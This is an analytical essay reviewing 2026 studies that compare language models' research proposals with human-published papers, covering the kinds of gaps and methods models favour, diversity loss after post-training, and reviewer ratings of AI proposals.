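Language models constantly produce text outside their training distribution, if that means text that never appeared in training, and Abreu and colleagues' models answered questions that none of their sources could. Almost no text is outside the distribution in the stricter sense of having zero probability, because these networks give every possible continuation at least a tiny probability. The size of that probability is usually what matters. An idea with a probability of one in a million would need about 690,000 draws for an even chance of appearing, and a judge with even a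 small error rate would lose it among the false alarms. Sampling alone therefore practically cannot reach such an idea, though a different prompt might make it far more likely.

A discovery can also depend on an observation that nobody has made. Nobody can work out from text alone what a new instrument would show, unless the answer follows from things people already know. This limits prediction, but people face the same limit, and an AI agent that can run experiments is no longer just predicting text. The limit is weaker in machine learning than in most sciences because many machine learning experiments need only a computer.

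Yann LeCun, a leading critic of language models, is associated with a more technical version. One of the LessWrong commenters explains it as follows. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but when it writes at length it continues its own text, which drifts a little further from human writing with every word. Once it makes a mistake, it continues as if the mistake were true and makes worse ones. The chess networks are some evidence against this as a general rule. They played whole games against Stockfish by continuing a record that contained their own earlier moves, and still outperformed their sources. But the players they learned from also blundered, so their training data included many positions that follow a blunder. A model writing a long argument for an unfamiliar idea has fewer comparable examples to draw on.

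*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning from experts who make mistakes, argues for a partial remedy in which the expert responds to the learner's own attempts. Both this remedy and post-training go beyond predicting a fixed body of text. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that prediction describes a model's task in training, not what kind of thing it is. The strongest models of late 2026 learn partly from checked outcomes, so theorems about pure imitation do not bound what they can do.

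Zhang and colleagues caution that their chess result, which comes from removing errors, is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. Nobody has proved that imitation can't lead to such solutions, and the example of joined facts shows one way it could, at least for ideas whose parts are already in the literature. When a model's proposals are modest, the more practical question is whether it can't produce bolder ones or just tends not to. An experimenter could test this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the request, the temperature or the number of draws. If bold and sound ideas then appeared, the model had the ability all along. If the ideas stayed modest, or became grand but empty, a better prompt would probably not be enough, and the model would need to learn something it did not get from the text.

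## Comparing the kinds of idea that models and researchers produce

In the largest comparison so far, Chen and colleagues gave models the titles and abstracts of a published paper's closest predecessors and compared the models' ideas with the paper's own. The models mostly proposed connecting separate lines of work, which motivates only about one in seven published machine learning papers. This result counts against the claim that models copy the most common kind of paper. It is less clear why models favour such connections, or whether their ideas are less ambitious than researchers'.

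### How the comparison worked

Chen and colleagues collected 5,994 papers published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2023 and 2026, and 5,689 from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers the natural sciences. For each of the 11,683 papers, a language model extracted the central idea and rewrote it as a short proposal with a motivation and a method. It also picked each paper's predecessors, with instructions to leave out textbook background, datasets, papers used only for comparison, and any work that the researchers could probably have done without. The machine learning papers had 6.5 predecessors on average.

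Nine models then proposed one idea for each set of predecessors. They included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026, and all nine are a step behind the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.4-mini, itself one of the nine, labelled every human and model idea by the gap that motivates it and the method that addresses it. Each label had seven options:

- **Gap:** a contradiction, a missing explanation, assumptions that are too narrow, missing evidence or measurements, separate lines of work that could be connected, a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources such as computing power.
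- **Method:** synthesis of separate work, extension to wider conditions, protection against failure, formal theory, empirical mapping, a concrete artifact or system, or optimization.

The student's paper on the new camera would probably count as a missing explanation addressed by empirical mapping. A model given earlier papers on colour correction and on image classifiers might instead generate a proposal for a classifier with built-in colour correction, on the grounds that the two lines of work have developed separately. That idea would count as a connection addressed by synthesis.

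### Two measures of difference

Chen and colleagues compared the mix of labels for each model with the mix for the human papers. If *h* is the share of human ideas in a category and *m* is the model's share, the total variation distance is

distance = ½ Σ |*h* − *m*|

The sum runs over the seven categories. It is halved because every point that a model adds to one category must come from another, so each shift is counted twice. The distance therefore equals the model's total excess over the human shares in the categories it overuses.

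The second measure, normalized entropy, describes how evenly one source spreads its ideas:

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p* ÷ ln 7

Here *p* is the share of ideas in each category. The result is 1 if all seven categories are equally common and 0 if every idea falls into one. It drops slowly at first as ideas concentrate in one category. A source with half its ideas in one category would score 0.82, and one with three quarters would score 0.52, if the rest were spread evenly over the other six.

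### The machine learning results

| Source | Gap is a missing connection | Gap distance | Gap entropy | Method is synthesis | Method distance | Method entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 14.0% | | 0.952 | 6.6% | | 0.968 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 0.447 | 0.699 | 35.5% | 0.288 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 0.448 | 0.676 | 41.6% | 0.350 | 0.835 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2% | 0.522 | 0.605 | 35.5% | 0.326 | 0.855 |
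| Qwen3-32B | 70.0% | 0.560 | 0.553 | 57.1% | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.5% | 0.586 | 0.542 | 46.5% | 0.399 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.9% | 0.579 | 0.525 | 37.8% | 0.397 | 0.819 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 0.598 | 0.505 | 59.9% | 0.533 | 0.641 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.4% | 0.643 | 0.438 | 44.0% | 0.532 | 0.683 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.3% | 0.683 | 0.383 | 51.1% | 0.523 | 0.679 |

Human papers were spread almost evenly over the categories, while every model put more than half of its ideas into one category, connecting ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of connecting ideas exceeded the human share by 44.7 points, which accounts for its entire distance of 0.447 from the human distribution, so it overused no other category. Apart from rounding, the same is true of every model except DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for which connecting ideas account for 57.5 of the 58.6 points.

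The models' ideas differ systematically from those in human papers. The distances are far from 0, the value they would have if the models matched the human distribution. The models did not copy the most common human choices either. Missing connections account for 14.0% of human papers, which is below the 14.3% average for seven categories, so at least one other gap must be more common. Synthesis is even further from being the most common method, since only 6.6% of human papers use it. Overuse of synthesis accounts for the whole distance in methods for four of the models, while the other five also overuse some other method.

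Model size doesn't seem to matter much. On the gap measure, GPT-OSS-120B was further from the human papers than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was further than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Qwen3-32B was slightly closer than Qwen3-8B.

In the natural sciences, 10.2% of human papers and between 24.3% and 54.2% of the models' ideas addressed a missing connection. The models therefore overused missing connections in both halves of the data, whereas copying the mode would have led them to favour whichever gap was most common in each half. But their overall departure from the human papers was smaller in the natural sciences, and missing connections explain less of it. For Qwen3-8B, they account for only 14 of 25 percentage points, so it also overused at least one other gap, possibly the most common one in those fields.

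*IdeaTaste* found a different pattern using broader categories, which recorded only the general type of contribution. Its agents also searched a large collection of papers themselves instead of receiving a handful. The AI proposals generally concentrated on methods more than the human papers of 2026 did, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite proposed a method at least 99% of the time in every research area. Most pairs of human papers share a type, which is possible only if one type makes up more than half of them. That type is probably methods, so at this level of detail the models seem to favor the most common type even more than researchers do.

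The two results are compatible. A model can nearly always propose a new method, as most researchers do, but build it by combining existing methods, which few researchers do. Whether models "imitate the typical paper" therefore depends partly on how narrowly one categorizes papers.

### Integrating and replacing

To see how the ideas relate to existing work, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini summarize each one in one sentence, then grouped the sentences by main verb. They did this for ideas from the human papers and from two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in both halves of the data.

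| Main verb | Two models' ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate | 34.2% | 2.35% |
| Unify | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| Replace | 0.92% | 9.13% |
| Decouple | 0.21% | 2.33% |

The two models also favoured popular topics. They produced 93% of the mentions of diffusion policy, which generates a robot's actions by removing noise step by step. There were two model ideas for every human one, so the models would have produced about 67% of the mentions if they and the researchers had mentioned it at the same rate. Human papers more often covered narrower topics, such as the importance of individual tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads).

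Critics of AI ideas often say that models combine published techniques and change one part of a known method. These figures support only the first claim, since replacing a part is ten times as common in human papers as in the models' ideas. Neither label shows how ambitious an idea is. Replacing a part can be as modest as swapping the penalty in a world model or as ambitious as the transformer. Combining can be ambitious too. Bisht and colleagues mention Claude Shannon, who founded information theory by bringing together probability theory and electrical engineering.

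GPT-5.4-mini also rated each idea from 0 to 3 for how superficially it combined earlier work, how precisely it identified a limiting factor, and how generic it sounded. Human papers averaged 0.00, 2.56 and 0.48. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more precise and less generic, averaging 0.02, 2.60 and 0.37. Most other models scored worse than the human papers, and 20.6% of Qwen3-8B's ideas were labelled superficial combinations. A model's ideas can therefore be specific and well written individually but narrow as a set, although these ratings depend entirely on another model's judgment.

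### More context and longer reasoning

An abstract leaves out most of a paper, so a model that sees only abstracts might resort to connecting them. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 papers, half from each field. They had Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the full text of each predecessor and write their own summaries, which replaced the abstracts. The share of connecting ideas rose from 45.6% to 55.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 48.9% to 52.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and both models' ideas moved further from the human papers on both gaps and methods.

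The second increase is small enough to be due to chance. The model also saw only a summary when it proposed the idea, so the test does not show what happens when a model works directly from full papers. A model that tends to describe papers in similar terms may have made them look easier to combine.

Letting the models reason at length before answering had a larger effect. On the machine learning papers, the share of connecting ideas rose from 73.8% to 85.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 66.2% to 73.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The distance for gaps rose from 0.598 to 0.719 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.522 to 0.593 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Longer reasoning may have led the models to settle more firmly on their first kind of idea, or it may have made them follow the request more closely, in which case the wording of the request matters.

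### Did the prompt ask for connections?

The prompt described the model as a scientist "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and told it to "synthesize the research gap". Because this wording might encourage synthesis, Chen and colleagues also tried a more neutral version that replaced "synthesizing" with "generating" and "synthesize" with "describe". They ran it on all 11,683 sets of predecessors with the same two models.

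| | Original wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, missing connection | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, synthesis | 38.7% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, missing connection | 52.2% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, synthesis | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The word "synthesize" therefore explains at most a small part of the shift in these two models. But the neutral prompt still encouraged the models to connect papers, because it kept the list of related papers and the request to find gaps in them. A stronger test would give a model one paper, or only a question, or tell it not to combine existing methods.

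Chen and colleagues extracted the human ideas by asking for each paper's innovation, its departure from earlier work and its key insight. Those questions draw attention to the one thing that a paper changed, whereas the models had to explain what several papers left open. The same idea could therefore be described in two ways and get different labels. The instructions to the labelling model reduce this risk by reserving "synthesis" for ideas in which joining separate lines of work is central, but the labels still depend on how an idea is described.

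Two of the researchers checked 150 of the labels. Their kappa was 0.84 for gaps and 0.81 for methods, much higher than the 0.45 that Birhane and colleagues reached. However, they saw the model's label and judged whether it was acceptable, and people agree on that more easily than on labels they each pick independently. They had also used the same 150 papers to refine the categories.

### Ambition, benchmarks and unpublished ideas

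None of the 14 categories is specific to ideas for beating a benchmark. A proposal to join two methods to top a leaderboard would count as a connection, and a proposal to join two fields to ask a new question might too. So although the study shows that models don't reproduce the usual mix of gaps and methods, it cannot show whether they propose more benchmark improvements or less ambitious work than researchers do.

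The comparison is also between a model's first idea and a researcher's published one. Before publishing a paper at ICML, researchers have usually dropped other ideas, run experiments and persuaded reviewers. They may also think first of combining two things they have just read about, then discard the idea because it is obvious or fails.

If 40% of researchers' first ideas connected separate lines of work, and these ideas were published a quarter as often as the rest, they would make up 14% of published papers (10 for every 60 others). Selection alone could thus reduce a large share of connecting ideas to the share that Chen and colleagues found. But it could explain all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's excess only if connecting ideas were published about one ninth as often as others, and all of GPT-OSS-120B's only if they were published about one twenty-ninth as often. Those rates seem too low, so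 selection probably explains only some of the gap. Researchers could measure its effect by giving people an hour with the same abstracts and instructions as the models.

### Whether the form of the task explains the shift

Studies of AI ideas often give the model a list of related papers, and connecting those papers is a natural response. Trehan and Chopra had a model combine the insights of two papers. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), one version of the prompt tells the model to find gaps, decide which ideas to borrow, and work out how to combine them.

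The same request produced far fewer connecting ideas in the natural sciences, so the form of the task cannot be the whole explanation. Machine learning methods may be easier to combine. A researcher can often add a component from one network to another in an afternoon, while combining two laboratory techniques may take months.

The human papers also drew on several earlier papers, but most of the researchers did not present their idea as a connection between them. For example, a researcher may read six papers, notice that they all share a doubtful assumption, and write a paper about that assumption.

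*IdeaTaste* suggests that the kind of idea a model favours may change with the task. In the area of automated research, where agents found their own literature, DeepSeek-V4-Flash tended to propose building benchmarks. Benchmark construction made up 22% to 27% of the tags describing its methods in three of the four set-ups, compared with 7% for human papers. In the fourth, where agents could see one another's proposals, it made up 13%. The tags don't record whether an idea connects separate lines of work, so they cannot show that the model stopped proposing such connections.

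### Whether models imitate literature reviews

Survey articles and related-work sections commonly list several papers and then name a gap. The gap is often that nobody has yet combined two lines of research. A model given a list of abstracts and asked to find a gap may therefore respond in the style of a literature review.

If models learned to propose missing connections from literature reviews, they are still copying something common, but from a different kind of text. A weaker form of the imitation argument would then hold, in which models imitate how researchers write about gaps instead of what they go on to study. This would also explain why ideas from different models resemble one another, since developers train them on much of the same public text. Nobody seems to have counted how often literature reviews describe a gap as a missing connection. A count close to the models' 59% to 82%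 would support this explanation, and one close to 14% would make it unlikely.

### How similar different models' ideas are

Chen and colleagues converted each proposal into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared proposals by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Identical embeddings score 1, and the score falls as they diverge. For the same set of predecessors, ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.83 against each other on average. The human idea scored 0.72 against Qwen3-8B's and 0.78 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. So the two models' ideas were more similar to each other than to the human idea, though some of that similarity may come from the models following the same instructions.

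Bisht and colleagues tested 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read the full text of 50 materials science papers and 52 biology papers and proposed ten new hypotheses to extend each paper. The table gives the average cosine similarity between hypotheses.

| Hypotheses compared | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
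| Same paper, different models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Asking a different company's model added little variety compared with asking the same model again. Bisht and colleagues calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. Ten materials hypotheses scored 2.9 when they came from one model and 3.6 when they came from ten different models. The biology scores were 2.6 and 3.1. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 and 7.4.

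As a control, the models were also asked to infer a paper's original hypothesis from a description of its experiments, a task with a definite answer. Models from different companies scored 0.77 and 0.81 on that task. Their open-ended answers were less alike, but the difference was smaller than one might expect for a question with many good answers.

The experiment has no human comparison. Ten scientists who read the same paper might also propose similar extensions, especially if the paper ends with suggestions for future work, as many do. The result does suggest that the cause of the narrowing is common to the four companies' models rather than a quirk of one company's training. Bisht and colleagues attribute the convergence to preference training, but they say only that the result is consistent with this. All 12 models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't separate its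 effect from that of pretraining.

### What post-training does to variety

Separating the two requires a model's pretrained version. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) make the closest comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release the checkpoints (saved versions) from each stage. They gave 13 versions, each with about 7 billion adjustable values, prompts from 15 tasks such as summarizing, mathematics and story writing, and drew 16 answers to each prompt. They then measured how much the answers differed in meaning and compared each version with the pretrained model.

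| Type of post-training | Diversity kept |
|---|---|
| Examples with written-out reasoning, then preferences, then checked outcomes | 38% |
| Examples from a wider range of sources, then preferences, then checked outcomes | 34% |
| Checked outcomes only | 93% |

Most of the loss in the first row came from the example stage, for which the developers used answers from only two other models. Training on checked outcomes alone reduced variety only a little. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. But in story writing, the effective number of distinct stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, though an automated judge preferred the newer stories more than 97% of the time.

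Turning off written-out reasoning did not restore the variety, except for a slight increase in story writing. That exception fits Chen and colleagues' finding that reasoning narrows research ideas, since both tasks are open-ended. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also compared stories written by pretrained models and their instruction-trained versions. The instruction-trained versions wrote much less varied stories, even when the prompt asked for several different ones.

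Training on scientific papers can narrow the range of ideas a model produces. *Sparks of Science* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on hypotheses from papers, one of the models scored lower on the distinctness of its ideas (0.63, down from 0.71), while its agreement with expert thinking improved.

Loss of variety doesn't explain why models favour connections in particular. Karouzos and colleagues compared many answers to the same prompt, whereas Chen and colleagues compared answers to thousands of prompts, with one answer per prompt. A model could give nearly the same answer to a prompt every time and still produce a balanced mix of ideas across prompts.

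The two effects might combine. Suppose the form of the task leads a pretrained model to propose a connection 30% of the time and each of the other six kinds about 12% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 would square these shares and rescale them, which raises connections to 52%. Cubing the shares instead raises connections to 74%. If post-training sharpens a model's preferences among kinds of idea in roughly this way, a mild preference from the prompt or from literature reviews could grow into the shares that Chen and colleagues observed. But nobody has shown that post-training affects research ideas the way a lower temperature would.

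### The missing comparison

The most informative next step would be to run Chen and colleagues' test on every stage of an open model such as Olmo 3. If the pretrained version already proposed connections about 60% of the time, the cause would be its pretraining text or the form of the task. If its share were near the human 14% and jumped after training on examples or preferences, post-training would be the main cause. If the share started at around 30% and grew at each stage, that would suggest that post-training strengthens an existing tendency. Karouzos and colleagues did not include research ideas among their 15 tasks, and no published study seems to have made this comparison.

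A pretrained model is awkward to test because it continues documents and does not reliably follow instructions. The experimenter would have to show it several sets of predecessors, each followed by a real paper's idea, and then a final set with the idea left blank. Those examples could steer the model, so they should contain the same mix of gaps as the human papers, and the post-trained versions should be given the same examples. Changing the form of the task at each stage, such as by supplying one predecessor instead of six, would separate the effect of the request from the effect of the text.

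## Comparing AI proposals with what researchers published next

Researchers can also compare AI ideas with the papers people wrote next, which show what projects a field chose to pursue. In two large 2026 studies that did this, the AI ideas were usually less varied than human papers and seldom resembled the papers that followed. These findings support the imitation argument less than they seem to, because a model that closely copied typical papers should often arrive at the same ideas as the people who write them.

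### Ideas that stay close to their starting papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They grouped papers into 155 research areas by their shared references, since papers that cite the same work tend to address related problems. Only nine of the areas were in computer science, so the results are mostly about other fields. To generate each idea, they gave an AI system the titles and abstracts of five related papers.

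They used five systems. The simplest prompted a model for an idea in one step. In AI Scientist, the model criticised and revised its idea over several rounds, and in ResearchAgent it generated a problem, then a method, then an experiment. Agent Laboratory simulated a conversation between a postdoc and a doctoral student, and Co-Scientist ran a tournament between hypotheses. All but the simplest could also search for other papers that existed at the time. Each system ran on four open-weight models and on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Every system's prompts included a request for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's included one for an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

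Tang and Yang had a model extract the question and method from every idea and paper, then converted these into embeddings. They measured the distance between two embeddings as 1 minus their cosine similarity, so identical texts have a distance of 0.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between two ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the average of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
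| Coverage: share of next year's commonest keywords that the ideas include | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The breadth measure compares the AI ideas with the starting papers, while the other two measures compare them with later papers that cite at least one starting paper. The AI ideas were more tightly clustered than the human papers in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics they were slightly more spread out, by 0.008, which could easily be chance, but they stayed closer to their starting papers and covered fewer of the next year's topics than the human papers did.

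In one example, the proposals stayed close to the starting papers. Five systems, all using the model Gemma-4-31B-IT, received five papers on networks that learn from graphs, which are data made up of points and links. Four of the systems proposed ways to combine techniques from those papers. One proposal, PolyWalk-LR, combined random walks, a special form of attention and a matrix of relations between labels, each from a different starting paper. The fifth system's proposal, GraphMamba, used a kind of network from outside those papers but still applied it to random walks.

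### Why the distances may exaggerate the gap

Measuring an idea's distance from the average of its starting papers makes blended ideas look unadventurous. Suppose five starting papers each have a similarity of 0.5 to one another. A later paper that repeated one of them exactly would be at a distance of 0.23 from their average, while an idea that blended all five evenly would be at a distance of 0. Chen and colleagues found that models mostly propose connecting separate lines of work, so this could explain part of the gap. It could also explain part of the difference in breadth, because blends tend to lie nearer the middle of a research area than the papers they combine.

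Some of the later human papers may also have little to do with the starting papers, because a paper counts if it cites any one of the five, even if only as the source of a dataset. Such papers raise the average human distance without building on the starting papers.

The prompts also differed in whether they favored ideas close to the starting papers. ResearchAgent asked for an original problem but told the model to keep the first paper as "the focal point", and its ideas were an average distance of 0.313 from the starting papers. Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest away of the AI systems' at 0.382, not far below the human 0.410. But its prompt told the model to specify which machine learning models to use, whatever the field, and an idea for applying machine learning to forest governance may be far from its starting papers for that reason alone. The simplest system, which could not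 search for other papers, had the closest ideas at 0.265.

Coverage favors the later human papers, since they come from the same year as the keywords and their authors knew what had happened since the starting papers appeared. Tang and Yang point out that the models could have had an advantage too, because their training text may have included papers from those later years. They therefore consider their estimate of the gap conservative. That is reasonable, although the small models in the study may have retained little information about particular fields. The keywords are also the most frequent 10%, so coverage measures how well ideas anticipate popular topics, not how bold they are.

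Tang and Yang also estimated each AI idea's impact from the citations of the 20 most similar earlier papers, adjusted for research area and year. The AI ideas averaged 0.387, against 0.492 for the later human papers. This is their weakest comparison because the method predicts citations poorly. When they tested it on human papers, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was only 0.155.

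These problems make the size of the gaps uncertain, but they probably don't explain all of them. The difference in breadth doesn't depend on later papers, and the AI ideas stayed closer to their starting papers with every system and model. The study's title goes further than its evidence, though, because Tang and Yang did not observe scientists using these systems and could not tell whether the systems narrowed anyone's research.

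### New methods for old questions

Tang and Yang's most relevant result for the imitation argument is that only 10.5% of the ideas introduced a new question, while 90.4% introduced a new method. They measured this by having a model compare the question and methods in each idea with those in its five starting papers. In computer science, the ideas almost always kept an existing question, while new questions were more common in sociology and business. When three models repeated the labelling independently, all three agreed on 74.0% of the question labels and 77.6% of the method labels.

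By this measure most of the ideas look incremental, because they leave the research question unchanged. However, Tang and Yang did not report the same figure for the later human papers. The models would nearly match researchers if only 15% of those papers introduced a new question, but would fall far short if 50% did. An ambitious idea can also address an old question, as the transformer did with translation.

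### Proposals for 2026 from the literature of 2025

*IdeaTaste* is closer to the subject because it covers only AI research, in four areas: machine learning systems (ways to train and run models efficiently), code generation, world models and automated research. For each area, it collected between 30,264 and 94,674 papers published up to the end of 2025. AI agents could search the abstracts of these papers and had at most 20 steps to write a proposal. *IdeaTaste* then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026. It treats these later papers as a record of what a community chose to work on, and does not assume that they are good.

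The agents ran on six models and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. In the main experiment, the researchers collected 300 proposals for each combination of model, area and set-up. In the four set-ups, agents received a description of the area either alone or with a topic, a list of the most common tasks and methods of 2025, or a topic and access to other agents' proposals.

The first measure compares the references in proposals and human papers. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and have 5 in common, they share 5 of 35 different works, or 14%. The researchers matched each proposal with the closest human paper and each human paper with the closest proposal. They averaged the overlap in each direction, then combined the two averages into a score that is high only if both are high.

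The second measure compares ideas. A model summarised each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search program found the five most similar proposals. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then judged under each heading whether any of the five substantially matched the paper. Three people who repeated 40 of its comparisons agreed with it 87.5% of the time on problems and approaches, 70% on motivations and 72.5% on plans.

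### Why researchers rarely match one another

To provide a baseline for these scores, the researchers applied the same measures to the human papers, comparing each 2026 paper with all the others in its area. The result, which they call the human level, was 16.4% to 20.8% for references and 10.5% to 13.9% for ideas.

The human level for ideas is low because researchers seldom publish two papers with the same approach in the same eight months. The score gives most weight to the headings on which matches are rare. If a share *p* of human papers has a match under a heading, that heading's weight is −log₂ *p*. The table shows the weights for machine learning systems, calculated from the published shares, and how many of the 2026 papers two of the models matched when their agents had a topic.

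| Heading | Weight | Matched by another 2026 paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 1.8 | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 1.2 | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.6 | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 3.8 | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

The type of contribution has almost no weight, because nearly every paper shares its type with another. Approach and plan together have nearly three quarters of the weight, so a paper that shared its problem and motivation with another paper, but not its approach or plan, would score about 27%. For the human level to be 100%, every paper would need a near-duplicate.

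On average, the AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level for references and 18% for ideas. In machine learning systems, for example, 18% of the human level is a score of about 2.4%. No set of proposals reached half the human level on either measure.

The comparison favours the human papers in one respect, because each had more than a thousand others to match, while each set of AI proposals contained only 300. The researchers therefore enlarged the sets for two models to the size of the human literature, which required 3.8 to 17 times as many proposals. The scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so set size explains little of the gap.

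### Shared problems, different approaches

The agents' proposals matched human papers on problems and motivations far more often than on approaches and plans. Human papers show the same pattern when compared with one another, because an approach is more specific than a problem. In machine learning systems, human papers match one another about 7 times as often on problems as on approaches. The ratio for Llama 4 Scout's proposals in the table is only somewhat higher, at about 11.

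*IdeaTaste* concludes that models are better at finding the directions a field will take than at turning them into concrete approaches, but the evidence depends on how broadly one defines a direction. When proposals and papers were labelled with broad tasks and methods, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agents covered most of what researchers worked on in automated research, at least when the agents had a topic and could see one another's proposals. But the table shows that the same model rarely found the specific problems in machine learning systems, matching fewer than 2% of them, compared with 28.3% for human papers.

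A proposal can take a different approach from the human paper without being less ambitious. One human paper, *ReMoE*, concerns networks in which only a few components, called experts, process each piece of text. On a device with little memory, most experts sit in slow storage, and fetching them takes time. *ReMoE* trains the network to reuse experts that are already in memory. One proposal from Qwen3.8-27B used the same idea. Another left the network unchanged and predicted from the user's prompt which experts to fetch early. Only the first proposal matches the human paper, but neither is obviously less ambitious than the other.

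### Repetition among the proposals

The researchers also measured how much the proposals in a set differed from one another. The score uses the same weights as before and is 100% if no two proposals match under any heading.

| Source | World models | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 84.3% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, area description only | 18.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with a topic | 52.5% | 62.2% |
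| K2 Horizon, area description only | 65.7% | 38.4% |
| K2 Horizon, with a topic | 80.5% | 80.3% |

No set of proposals was as varied as the human papers, but K2 Horizon's came close when its agents had assigned topics. Much of the repetition therefore seems to come from giving every agent the same open request. Assigning topics is an easy way to reduce it, but did not bring the proposals much closer to what researchers published.

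When a model was given no topic, the subjects it proposed most often only partly matched the most common ones in the field. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash often proposed benchmarks, which were also among researchers' most common subjects. But its proposals shifted systematically towards verifying scientific claims, which made up 23% of their task labels and at most about 5% of those for researchers' papers.

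### What the reviewers thought

A proposal that matches no later paper could still be a good idea that nobody has tried, so the researchers asked eleven people with reviewing experience to rate 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. Two reviewers rated each document. The scores below are out of 100.

| Quality | 2026 papers | AI proposals | Gap |
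|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 9 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 11 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 12 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20 |

The proposals were nearly as well presented as the papers, but reviewers thought them much less likely to work. Proposals that matched no 2026 paper scored lowest on expected success, at 46.6 compared with 54.2 for those that matched one. The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

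The scores don't support so strong a conclusion. Matched and unmatched proposals had almost the same scores for contribution (45.5 and 45.1) and similar overall ratings (39.2 and 37.9). Expected success differed by 7.6 points between groups of 48 proposals, on a scale with only five steps, so some of the difference may be chance. Individual scores also varied widely. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall score of 75 and took it for a human paper, while a real 2026 paper scored 25 and its reviewer thought it looked AI-generated.

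The blinding was weak, since reviewers marked 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the human papers. Reviewers who distrust AI ideas could have given lower scores to documents they believed a model had written, and the study's design cannot separate that effect from a difference in quality.

The abstracts probably helped reviewers guess, and they may also have raised the human scores directly. Abstracts of finished papers usually report results, while a proposal can only promise them. *ReMoE*, for example, claimed a 26% improvement in the reuse of experts in its abstract. The researchers removed results from the summaries that reviewers saw, but they describe no such step for the abstracts. A reviewer who reads that a method worked will expect it to succeed, which could explain why the gap was largest on the question about likely success.

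The reviewers' low scores for expected success also fit poorly with the complaint that AI ideas are too safe. Small changes to proven methods usually work, so a model that mostly proposed them should score well on feasibility and expected success. The low scores fit better with a model that is overconfident about what will work. That overconfidence could come partly from the missing records of failed projects, though the study did not test this.

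### Whether researchers simply knew more

The agents could search only papers published by the end of 2025, while someone who published in August 2026 could have read seven more months of research. *IdeaTaste* acknowledges this difference and therefore advises treating the human level as a reference line. Its researchers can't correct for the difference because nobody knows what each author had read.

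Another of their tests gives an indirect answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's training data could have included papers up to March 2026, so they split the 2026 papers into January to March and April to August to check whether the model had benefited from seeing the earlier ones. If it had, or if authors' newer information mattered a great deal, its proposals should match the earlier papers better. Relative to the human level, they did so in only 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Newer publications therefore don't seem to explain much of the gap, although this is one small model. However, a date limit on papers can't equalise what authors know from unpublished sources.

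Memory of the 2026 papers doesn't seem to have helped the other models either. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished training before 2026, averaged 26% of the human level for ideas, while the four newer models averaged 14%.

### Whether matching rewards conventional choices

A proposal scores well if it resembles what many researchers went on to do. In the same test on translation research in 2017, a proposal to drop word-by-word reading would have matched the transformer paper and perhaps nothing else, while a proposal to adjust the best existing systems could have matched dozens of papers that people have since forgotten. A set of such adjustments would have scored higher than a set that anticipated the most important paper of the year.

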